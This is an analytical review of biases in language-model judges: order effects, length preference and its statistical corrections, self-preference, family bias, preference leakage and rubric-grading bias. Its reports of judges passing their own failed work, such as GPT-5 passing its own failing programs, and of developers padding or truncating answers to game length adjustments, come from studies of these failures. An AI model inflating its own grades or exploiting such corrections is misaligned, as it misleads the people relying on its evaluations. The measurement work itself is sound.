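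Even the direction of the bias can change between studies. When Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini compare closely matched replies, the first reply won most of the runs on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model compared summaries and usually favoured the second. Of the 329 pairs on which it was sensitive to order, it chose whichever summary came second both times for 273 and whichever came first both times for 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second position more strongly, by 794 pairs to 1, although its bias on MT-Bench was a modest 0.041. The studies used different material and probably different prompts, and either could explain the reversal. Developers therefore have to measure a judge's order bias on the benchmark's own conversations, with its own prompt, rather than subtract a published figure.

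### Wrong answers and missing context

The answers a judge compares can also mislead it on questions it would otherwise get right. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two weak chatbots' answers to ten maths questions, with each pair shown in both orders. In 14 of the 20 judgments, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct, even though it could solve such problems when asked separately.

Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before grading reduced the failures to 6. GPT-4 could still see the chatbots' answers, however, and sometimes copied their mistakes. One problem was to count the integers that satisfy |x + 5| < 10. GPT-4 found the correct answer, 19, when it worked alone, but as a judge it repeated a chatbot's faulty solution and answered 20.

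Reference-guided grading worked better. GPT-4 first solved the problem without seeing the chatbots' answers, and the researchers then included that solution in the judging prompt. Failures fell from 14 in 20 to 3 in 20, a large drop, although ten questions are too few to estimate failure rates precisely.

The quality of a reference answer depends on who wrote it, and a judge that writes its own will get it wrong if it can't solve the problem. References are also less useful in open conversation, where a good reply may look nothing like the reference. The strongest newer judges need less help. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 matched 96% of JudgeBench's correctness labels and Llama 3.3 70B matched only 66%, so the choice of judge still matters a great deal.

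Missing context can also mislead a judge. GPT-4 received the turns of one MT-Bench conversation in separate prompts. The user first asked for ideas for turning famous paintings into activities for children, then for a plan for "your second example". Chatbot A correctly wrote a plan for its own second example, a Dalí painting, but GPT-4 marked it down because the other chatbot's second example was the *Mona Lisa*.

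Showing the judge both full conversations at once largely fixed this for MT-Bench's two turns, but in longer conversations a judge may pay uneven attention to different turns. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well models that process audio judge the safety of spoken dialogues of 3 to 10 turns, and found that their performance depended considerably on which turn was at issue. Swapping the order of two conversations would not correct this, because each turn would keep its position within its conversation.

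### Padded and mismatched answers

To test the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues chose 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list. GPT-4 reworded each item without adding information, and the researchers put the reworded items before the originals, doubling the length of the list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did in 2 (8.7%). One padded answer explained DNA transcription and translation twice, and GPT-3.5 praised it for being more detailed.

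GPT-4's good result shows that it could usually detect plain repetition, but not that it would avoid favoring answers padded with new but irrelevant material.

In *The Unreliable Judges*, Alvarez-Arenas, Jimenez-Carretero and colleagues (2026) compared six LLM judges with 71 human experts. They shuffled the questions and answers so that the answers no longer fitted, which, unlike an irrelevant change, should greatly affect the scores. Short answers lost their high scores, but long ones kept theirs. The long answers' high scores are unlikely to be justified, even though a long medical answer might happen to say something useful about another question.

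The LLM judges' scores also correlated with answer length and variety of vocabulary, while the experts' scores did not. Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues then altered the models' internal activity directly and concluded that wordiness was a major cause of the judges' preference for AI-written answers.

Norman and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They correlated the difference in length between two answers with the judge's verdict, and the correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They recommend that researchers stop treating length bias as a leading concern in ordinary pairwise comparisons, but warn that they tested only one prompt and switched off the models' extended reasoning.

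These near-zero correlations with length are weak evidence that the bias has gone. If better answers tend to be longer, even an impartial judge should produce a positive correlation, so the values are surprising. A judge that prefers long answers could also show no correlation if the long answers in the sample happened to be worse.

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges that assess text about images, uses a more informative measure:

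length bias = accuracy when the longer answer is better − accuracy when the shorter answer is better

If a judge is right 90% of the time when the longer answer is better but 60% of the time when the shorter one is, its length bias is 30 percentage points. This measure is imperfect because pairs in which the shorter answer is better may be harder for other reasons. It also requires trustworthy labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a reference that had full marks for both a suitable article title and a long, incoherent text that contained a title among poems and unrelated instructions, so a judge that correctly preferred the short answer would have disagreed with the reference.

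### Adjusting for length with a regression

Researchers who can't edit thousands of answers can estimate the effect of length statistically. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) does this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 single instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each chatbot's answers with those of a baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo, and the chatbot's score is its win rate. AlpacaEval's designers originally did not correct for length because people also preferred longer answers. But developers could exploit the judge's preference, probably far more than they could exploit a person's.

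Dubois and colleagues model the probability that a chatbot beats the baseline as 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z is the sum of three terms:

- Model term = θₘ − θ_b, the general difference in strength between the chatbot and the baseline
- Length term = φ × tanh(ΔL / s), where ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the standard deviation of such differences
- Instruction term = (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ, which allows for some instructions being harder than others

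The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so lengthening an answer that is already much longer than the baseline's has little further effect. After fitting the regression to the judge's verdicts, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted win rate over all the instructions. This average estimates how often the chatbot would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, if the model term is −0.2, the length term is 0.6 and the instruction term is 0, the chatbot has a 60% chance of winning. With the length term set to zero, its chance is 45%.

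Adjusting for length raised the win rate of Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were on average about a third shorter than the baseline's, from 29.0% to 40.4%. Across 38 chatbots, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena increased from 0.94 to 0.98, although the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Since Arena voters also like long answers, the higher correlation suggests that the judge gave length more weight than people did.

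Dubois and colleagues also instructed chatbots to be either concise or as detailed as possible. The range of scores narrowed for some chatbots much more than for others:

| Chatbot | Original win rate, concise to detailed | Adjusted win rate, concise to detailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% to 64.3% | 41.9% to 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% to 24.6% | 23.0% to 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% to 24.4% | 18.2% to 30.3% |
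| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% to 23.2% | 21.6% to 33.8% |

For Claude 2.1 and the older GPT-4, most of the gap remained. Some of it may be deserved, since a model told to be concise can leave out something useful. But developers can still exploit it. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) raised one model's adjusted win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length it was told to aim for.

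A developer could also exploit the length correction by cutting a chatbot's weak answers to a few characters and leaving the good ones intact. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% before adjustment and 25.9% after. They added a penalty on large estimated length effects, which reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2% but did not eliminate the advantage.

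### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena introduced a similar adjustment in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add features of style to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks the chatbots. The probability that A beats B becomes

1 / (1 + e^(b − a − γ₁z₁ − γ₂z₂ − …)),

where a and b are the chatbots' strengths as before, each z is a difference in style between the two answers, and each γ is the estimated effect of that difference on votes. The features are length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For length, Li and colleagues divide the difference by the combined length of both answers. A gap of 20 tokens (short pieces of text) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

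Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later extension that also adjusts for emoji count and how positive or negative the answer's tone is.

These results concern human voters, not LLM judges. Arena is meant to record what users prefer, so a preference for longer answers or tidy formatting isn't necessarily a bias. The adjusted ranking instead estimates how users would vote if the chatbots wrote in a similar style.

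### When longer answers are better

A more basic problem with both regressions is that an answer may be long because it explains its reasoning or includes a warning that a shorter answer leaves out. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. A regression on votes or verdicts can't separate a preference for the explanation from a preference for length. If it attributes the whole preference to length, it scores thorough chatbots too low.

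In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six LLM judges graded answers against rubrics. Longer answers to the same question usually scored higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74, but the paper concludes that the judges rewarded answers for meeting more criteria rather than for being longer. Answers by Claude Sonnet 5 were 2.3 times as long as those by GPT-5.6 Luna, yet the two models' average scores were almost identical, at 0.868 and 0.875.

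That is plausible for a judge with a specific rubric, but a comparison between two models can't rule out a length bias. The averages could also have been equal if Sonnet's answers met slightly fewer criteria but the judges favoured their length. The result is also hard to extend to judges that, like those in the MT-Bench experiments, have no detailed criteria.

Length had a particularly strong association with scores in Ansari and colleagues' simulated medical consultations. The eight models each played the doctor in 200 consultations, and then ranked the resulting conversations from first to eighth. The models also scored them from 0 to 5 on five broad qualities, such as accuracy and completeness. Ansari and colleagues estimated the effect of doubling the length of the responses, allowing for the question, the judge, the model that wrote them and the order of presentation:

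| Material | Places gained in the ranking | Points gained in the average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single answers to doctors' questions | 1.31 | 0.59 |
| Consultations, first 2 turns | 1.66 | 0.68 |
| Consultations, first 4 turns | 2.83 | 1.15 |
| Consultations, first 6 turns | 3.00 | 1.23 |
| Consultations, all 8 turns | 2.70 | 1.15 |

A gain of nearly three places out of eight would move an average chatbot close to the top. The association was stronger in longer consultations than in single answers, but doubling the length of an eight-turn consultation also adds much more text than doubling the length of one answer. The extra words in a consultation may also be questions about symptoms that a good doctor would ask.

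An experiment could separate these explanations by having the same model write short and long versions of each reply with the same medical content, then assigning them to judges at random. Ratings from physicians would also help by showing whether the longer consultations really were better. Ansari and colleagues had begun a blinded physician review but had not finished it when they published their results.

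## Separating self-preference from better answers

An LLM judge that ranks its own answers first may be favouring itself, or its answers may be the best. Benchmarks often use a leading model as the judge, and leading models tend to write good answers, so both explanations are plausible. Researchers can test for order bias by reversing the order of two answers without changing their text, but they can't test for self-preference by swapping the authors, because another model would have written a different answer.

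Zheng and colleagues examined whether LLM judges favoured their own answers on MT-Bench in 2023. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than the human labellers did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. But both judges also favoured some other chatbots more than the humans did, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the judges had a self-preference. A controlled experiment would have required rewriting one model's answers in another model's style without changing their quality, which the researchers considered difficult.

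Labelling mistakes could create such a gap even if the judge were impartial. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of comparisons, and labellers choose at random a fifth of the time and correctly otherwise. They would give GPT-4 a win rate of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%. An error-free judge would give it 80%, and the extra 6 points would look like self-preference.

### Changing the judge instead of the answer

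*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is misleading to test for self-preference by comparing the scores a judge gives its own answers with the scores it gives other answers. The study used four families of open-weight models (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5). For each of 194 prompts, judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the study measures family bias, but the same reasoning applies to self-preference.

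Each comparison gives out one point, which the two answers share if the judge's verdict changes with their order. Awuni and colleagues break down the average support that a judge gives a family as follows:

support = 0.5 + b + g

Here b is the family's general strength, and g is any extra support that this particular judge gives it. Both average zero across the four families, and g also averages zero across the four judges. There are two ways to look for bias:

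- Same judge, different families: support for its own family minus its average support for the other three = 4/3 × (b + g)
- Same family, different judges: support from its own judge minus average support from the other three judges = 4/3 × g

The first comparison includes b, so a judge from a strong family looks biased even if g is zero. In the second, the family's strength cancels out. The two methods give very different results:

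| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from other judges | Same family, different judges | Same judge, different families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

Qwen and Yi have the same size of family bias, but the first method makes Qwen appear heavily biased and Yi not at all, because Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's were the weakest. The average bias was 6.7 percentage points, which Awuni and colleagues note is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in a top ten from AlpacaEval 2.0.

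The judges in this study were not very good. They changed their verdict in 55.4% of cases when the answers swapped places. The study counted each reversal as a tie, which probably hid some of the family bias, so the true effect could be larger. But the results may not apply to the stronger and more consistent judges that benchmarks use now. Ansari and colleagues used the same principle with newer models on medical answers, and each of the eight judges ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did.

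Comparing judges controls for differences in quality that they all detect, but it doesn't show why they disagree. If Gemma models write short answers and Gemma judges rate short answers higher, a Gemma judge will favor Gemma's answers more than other judges do, even without identifying which model wrote them.

### Answers that researchers can check

When a question has a known correct answer, researchers can check directly whether a judge's preference for its own answer is justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using competition maths, multiple-choice factual questions and short programming tasks. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families each compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair of answers in both orders.

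Chen and colleagues focus on questions that only one of the two models got right, and use two measures:

- Legitimate self-preference = cases where the judge chose its own answer and was right / all cases where it chose its own answer
- Harmful self-preference = cases where the judge chose its own wrong answer / all cases where its own answer was wrong

On the maths questions, Qwen 2.5 72B's self-preference was legitimate 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time, compared with 73% on the factual questions. Stronger models were generally more likely to choose their own answer in these cases, although they made fewer mistakes overall.

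Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models prefer themselves mostly for good reason, but the legitimate rate is weak evidence for this because it depends so much on how often the model answers correctly. Suppose a judge is right and another model wrong on 95 questions, and the reverse is true on 5. If the judge always chose its own answer without reading either one, its self-preference would be 95% legitimate and 95% of its verdicts would be correct, but its harmful rate would be 100%. The same effect probably explains part of the strong correlation that Chen and colleagues found between a model's accuracy at answering questions and its accuracy as a judge.

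A high harmful rate doesn't prove favouritism either. A model that gets a question wrong may be unable to answer it, and would then accept the same mistake from any model. To test this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge is only unsure, it should vote for its own wrong answer and the other model's about equally often.

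| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own wrong answer | Probability of voting for another model's wrong answer | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | 19.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, factual questions | 46.8% | 39.5% | 7.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, maths | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |

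Across the experiments they repeated, this baseline accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference. About half of the results were still statistically significant, so some self-preference remained, especially in the larger Qwen models. The remainder could partly reflect differences between the mistakes, since a strong model's wrong answer may be more convincing than a weak model's. Roytburg and colleagues reduced this problem by using only cases where both models gave the same wrong answer, and the results were similar but less precise. Some samples are also very small; Qwen 2.5 72B got only 20 maths questions wrong.

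Even a judge with no favouritism can give itself an unfair advantage on a benchmark, because it is least able to spot its own mistakes. Suppose a judge and a rival each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. Both are right on 70 and both are wrong on 10, so each has 10 questions that only it got right. The judge recognizes the correct answer when it can solve the question itself, and otherwise guesses. It will award itself all 10 questions that only it got right and about 5 of the 10 that only the rival got right. On these 20 questions, it therefore wins by about 15 to 5 when the true result is a draw.

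Roytburg and colleagues would correctly find no self-preference in this judge, since it guesses just as readily about other models' wrong answers. Its score is still biased. Benchmark designers who let a model judge itself should therefore consider the full harmful rate, not only the part above the baseline.

Asking the judge to reason before its verdict might help with both problems. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained to reason at length had the lowest rates of it on maths and factual questions. Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning gave an inconsistent benefit over their baseline and increased self-preference in some Qwen models. Reasoning may mostly help a judge find the right answer, which would improve its judgments of all models' answers without removing its favouritism.

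### Human scores as the reference

For open-ended replies, researchers need another way to account for quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores in a regression:

judge's score = α + δ + β × human score + γ × own + λ × family + η + error

- α is a constant shared by all judges.
- δ is the judge's general leniency.
- β is how much the judge's score rises when the human score rises by 1.
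- γ is the judge's self-preference. "Own" is 1 if the judge wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
- λ is family bias. "Family" is 1 if a different model from the judge's family wrote the answer and 0 otherwise.
- η adjusts for the quality being scored, such as helpfulness.

Suppose β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the other terms are 0. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge will score another model's answer 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and its own 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65. The regression attributes the difference of 0.25 to self-preference. It also includes δ, so a judge's leniency towards all models isn't counted as self-preference.

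Spiliopoulou and colleagues applied this to 596 prompts, including some from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered every prompt, giving 5,364 answers, and then served as judges. Three trained annotators also scored each answer on up to six qualities, and the mean of their scores was the human score.

The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed positive self-preference, while Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost none. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than the human scores would predict, mainly on faithfulness to the information provided. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not.

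The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where judges gave most models an average between 0.90 and 1.00, but they could still reverse the order of two closely matched models. With nine judges and 90% confidence intervals, about one false positive would be expected even if no judge had a self-preference. Similar effects in several judges from the same families are harder to explain by chance.

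### When human scores are noisy

A more serious weakness is that the regression treats the human scores as accurate measures of quality. If those scores contain random error, the regression will only partly adjust for real differences in quality between models, and the rest will appear as self-preference.

Take a judge that gives every answer exactly the score it deserves. Its own answers really are better than the other models' by an average of 0.2. The human scores are right on average, but half of their variance within each group of answers is noise. (The two groups are the judge's own answers and everyone else's.)

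1. Within each group, the noise halves the regression's estimate of β, from 1 to 0.5. A human score that is 1 point higher reflects only 0.5 points of extra quality on average.
2. The noise averages out over many answers, so the human scores still show the full 0.2 gap between the groups.
3. The regression expects this gap to raise the judge's scores by only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
4. The judge's scores actually differ by 0.2, so the regression reports a self-preference of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

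The false effect equals the true quality gap multiplied by the share of noise, and more data won't remove it. If the judge's answers were 0.2 worse than the others and the share of noise were one half, the regression would give a self-preference of −0.1, so an impartial judge would appear biased against its own answers.

Realistic levels of noise in human ratings can make a judge's better answers look like self-preference. In the study by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha between individual annotators averaged 0.28, and experts often agree no better. If we treat alpha as an intraclass correlation (ICC), the reliability of a three-person average is 3 × 0.28 / (1 + 2 × 0.28), or about 0.54, so about 46% of the variance in that average is noise. A judge whose answers were truly 0.04 better than average could then show a false self-preference of about 0.02, the size of the effects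 in the study. The same formula gives a reliability of about 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.33 for logical robustness.

All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but that is partly because most answers scored near the top of the scale.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that variability in the human scores can inflate their estimates. Some of their robustness checks don't address this because they rely on the same human scores. These checks controlled for length, tried curved relationships between human and judge scores, and used a model designed for ordered ratings.

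Two other checks are more informative. Replacing the human scores with average scores from LLM judges in a different family produced a similar pattern of self-preference. Human error is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, although the LLM scores could also be noisy. Removing some of the weakest models reduced self-preference slightly, but it stayed significant for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. False self-preference would also shrink in this test, because removing weak models narrows the quality gap between a strong judge and the rest.

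The negative result for Llama 3 8B is also hard to explain by noise. People saw little difference between the models on faithfulness, and noise does not create false self-preference when the models' average quality is the same.

A stronger test would combine the regression with Awuni and colleagues' approach. If noisy human scores make GPT-4o's answers look underrated, impartial judges from every family should score those answers higher than the regression predicts. If only GPT-4o scores them higher, noise doesn't explain the difference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues could make this comparison with their existing data by adding a term to the regression for each model that wrote answers.

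Matching answers by quality doesn't rule out that a judge chooses its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared answers whose average scores from two other LLMs were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. It measured how often each judge chose its own answer, relative to a baseline from comparisons that did not involve its answers. Stronger models were often more biased. But the two LLMs' scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points, more than twice the margin for calling two answers equal.

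When a strong and a weak model receive the same noisy score, the strong model's answer is more likely to be the better one, so choosing it may be correct. In a check on deliberately close cases, human experts agreed with 79.8% of the decisions about whether two answers were equal in quality, so the matching was reasonable but far from exact. Roytburg and colleagues saw a similar trend on questions with checkable answers, which gives some independent support to the finding about stronger models.

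### Recognition, familiar wording and labels

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarized news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those written by people or the other models, and answered separately which summary was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 recognized its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

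The study also detects self-preference without human ratings. If two models compare their own summaries with each other's by the same standard, the rates at which they prefer their own should add up to 100%. For instance, if one prefers its own 60% of the time, the other should do so 40% of the time. The total was above 100% for every pair of models.

Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relationship. The researchers say this correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes self-preference. Training a model to choose its own summary in the recognition test may instead have carried over to the preference test, because both tests asked it to choose from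 the same pairs.

Later results have further weakened the case for self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as judges, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. Both judges were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for their own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior ones.

Familiar wording may also cause self-preference. An LLM assigns a probability to each token in a text, and text that resembles its own tends to be more predictable to it. Awuni and colleagues measured this for every answer and found that the typical probability per token was about 0.50 when the judge and the answer came from the same model family and 0.25 when they didn't. After they accounted for predictability, their estimate of family bias fell by 61%. This suggests that familiarity matters but doesn't prove it, because similar training may also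 lead models to write and judge answers by similar standards.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in wording by having ten recent models choose sentences for a story from the same list of 200 prewritten ones. Each model made 30 selections of 20 sentences. All ten then scored every selection out of 7 without knowing which model had made it. Kimi K2.6 scored its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. But the other judges also tended to like Kimi's selections. After Chae and colleagues excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same score and adjusted for judges' leniency and the general quality of each model's selections, the remaining self-preference was 0.003 points.

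They interpret this as evidence against familiarity, because each model had a characteristic way of choosing sentences, so its own selections should have been familiar to it. But every model used the same ready-made sentences, which removed the familiarity with wording that Awuni and colleagues measured. The result is therefore consistent with judges responding to familiar wording.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues told the judges that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". The first label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the second, regardless of who had made the selection. All ten judges gave higher scores with the first label. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores but lowered scores for feasibility.

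A judge can therefore favour work because it believes the work is its own. But most benchmarks hide authors' names, so this would matter only if the judge worked out who had written an answer. Revealing the names may not have the same effect as telling the judge that an answer is "your own", since a model may not know which name refers to it. That could explain why Ansari and colleagues found so little change when they named the models.

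### Models trained on the judge's answers

Developers often train new models on answers written by existing ones. If one of those existing models later serves as a judge, it may favour the new model's answers because they resemble its own. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this effect directly in *Preference Leakage*, which is also their name for it.

In one experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, were then trained on each set of answers. Each of these "students" competed against students of the other two "teachers" on prompts from AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult questions, and the teachers judged the answers.

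For each pair of teachers, the preference leakage score measures how much better each student does when its own teacher is the judge:

leakage for one student = (win rate from its own teacher − average win rate from both teachers) / average win rate from both teachers

The final score is the average of the two students' scores. If each teacher gives its own student a 60% win rate, each student's average win rate across the two teachers is 50%, and the leakage score is 10/50 = 20%. As in Awuni and colleagues' method, different judges score the same answers, so differences in quality largely cancel out.

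| Teachers | Leakage with Mistral students | Leakage with Qwen students |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

All the large effects involve Gemini. GPT-4o and Llama may have favored similar answers, so each would have rated the other's student about as highly as its own. A score near zero therefore shows only that the two judges treated the students alike, not that either judge is impartial.

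Leakage also depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that supplied the training data. For the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when close relatives of the teachers replaced them as judges, such as GPT-4 Turbo for GPT-4o. It fell to 2.8% with more distant relatives, such as GPT-3.5. When Li and colleagues mixed the teachers' answers with other training data, leakage rose with the teachers' share, and they found no safe threshold.

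Leakage also depended on the type of training. Students that learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers had a leakage score of 5.2%, much lower than the score of those that learned to imitate the teachers' answers. Showing a model a few of the teacher's answers as examples, without training it, produced no positive leakage.

The judges could not reliably recognize their students' work, with accuracy between 30% and 53% depending on the judge and the test. A small text classifier identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time, so the students' answers had distinctive features. Judges could favour those features without recognizing whose answer they were reading.

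To find out which features mattered, Li and colleagues had another model, Qwen3 8B, rewrite the answers. For the students of GPT-4o and Gemini, leakage fell from 17.5% to 9.0% after Qwen neutralized the answers' style, to 9.8% after it changed the formatting, and to 11.2% after it changed the wording. For the students of Llama and Gemini, changing the wording made almost no difference, while changing the style or formatting reduced leakage from 18.8% to about 14.5%. The rewriting may also have changed the quality of the answers or added features of Qwen's style, so these figures are only a rough guide to the causes.

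Preference leakage is harder to avoid than ordinary self-preference because a benchmark can exclude the judge from the ranking, but most developers don't disclose which models' answers they trained on. Li and colleagues tried to reduce the bias in GPT-4's verdicts on its students. Measured against human preferences, GPT-4 wrongly preferred a student more often than it wrongly preferred the student's opponent, a gap of 17.8 points. Telling GPT-4 to avoid the bias did not reduce the gap, and neither did paraphrasing the answers. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples cut it to 7.3 points.

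## Self-preference in rubric grading and multi-turn medical conversations

Rubrics might reduce self-preference because the judge only decides whether one answer meets one criterion, which leaves less room for subjective judgment than choosing between its own answer and a rival's. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested whether the bias persists under rubric grading, using twelve models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, GPT and Claude families. Each model wrote answers and then judged all twelve models' answers, including its own.

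Their measure looks only at the criteria that an answer fails, and counts how often the judge passes them anyway:

- Overestimation rate = failed criteria that the judge marks as met / all failed criteria
- Self-preference ratio = overestimation rate for the judge's own answers / average overestimation rate for unrelated models' answers

A judge that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. A judge that is equally lenient to all models has a ratio of 1. The second rate excludes models from the judge's own family, so a family bias can't inflate it.

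### Criteria that software can check

On two benchmarks, software determines whether an answer meets a criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. LiveCodeBench asks for programs, and each criterion is a test the program should pass.

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1, but most were close to 1 and only two were clearly higher. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, based on 7 wrongly passed criteria out of 32, so its true value could easily be 1. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 passed 128 of its own 337 failures (38%) but only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 20. The ratio was 6.0 for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B.

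GPT-5 wrote the best code in the group, so its mistakes may be harder to see. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as the other model's. Using the same tests controls for their difficulty, but two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, and GPT-5 may still be worst at spotting the kind of mistake it makes.

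Nine open-weight judges also had to identify which programs they had written. Their combined ratio was 1.88 for their own programs that they recognized and 0.72 for those they didn't. Recognition might cause the bias, but judges may also be more likely to identify a program as their own if it looks correct to them.

The ratio can also rise when a judge improves. Suppose a judge's error rate falls from 10% to 6% on its own answers and from 10% to 3% on others'. It makes fewer mistakes on both, but its ratio doubles from 1 to 2. This may be why more reasoning didn't appear to help on IFEval. When Claude Sonnet used low reasoning effort instead of the default setting, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92%, but its ratio also rose from 0.98 to 1.56.

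### A vote of five models as the reference

HealthBench's criteria came from physicians, but no physician checked whether the twelve models' answers met them. Pombal and colleagues instead used the majority verdict of five models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-oss-120B, Qwen 3 235B, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B. The last column below shows how many points out of 100 each judge added to its own HealthBench score compared with the majority verdict, after allowing for the judge's general leniency.

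| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Effect on own score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 8.3% | 5.4% | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.1% | 48.4% | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 10.2% | 9.1% | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 8.4% | 8.4% | 1.00 | −1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.1% | 3.3% | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17.0% | 24.1% | 0.71 | −0.2 |

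Six of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1, four had a ratio clearly below 1, and two had ratios too close to 1 to classify. Self-preference on HealthBench therefore depends on the judge.

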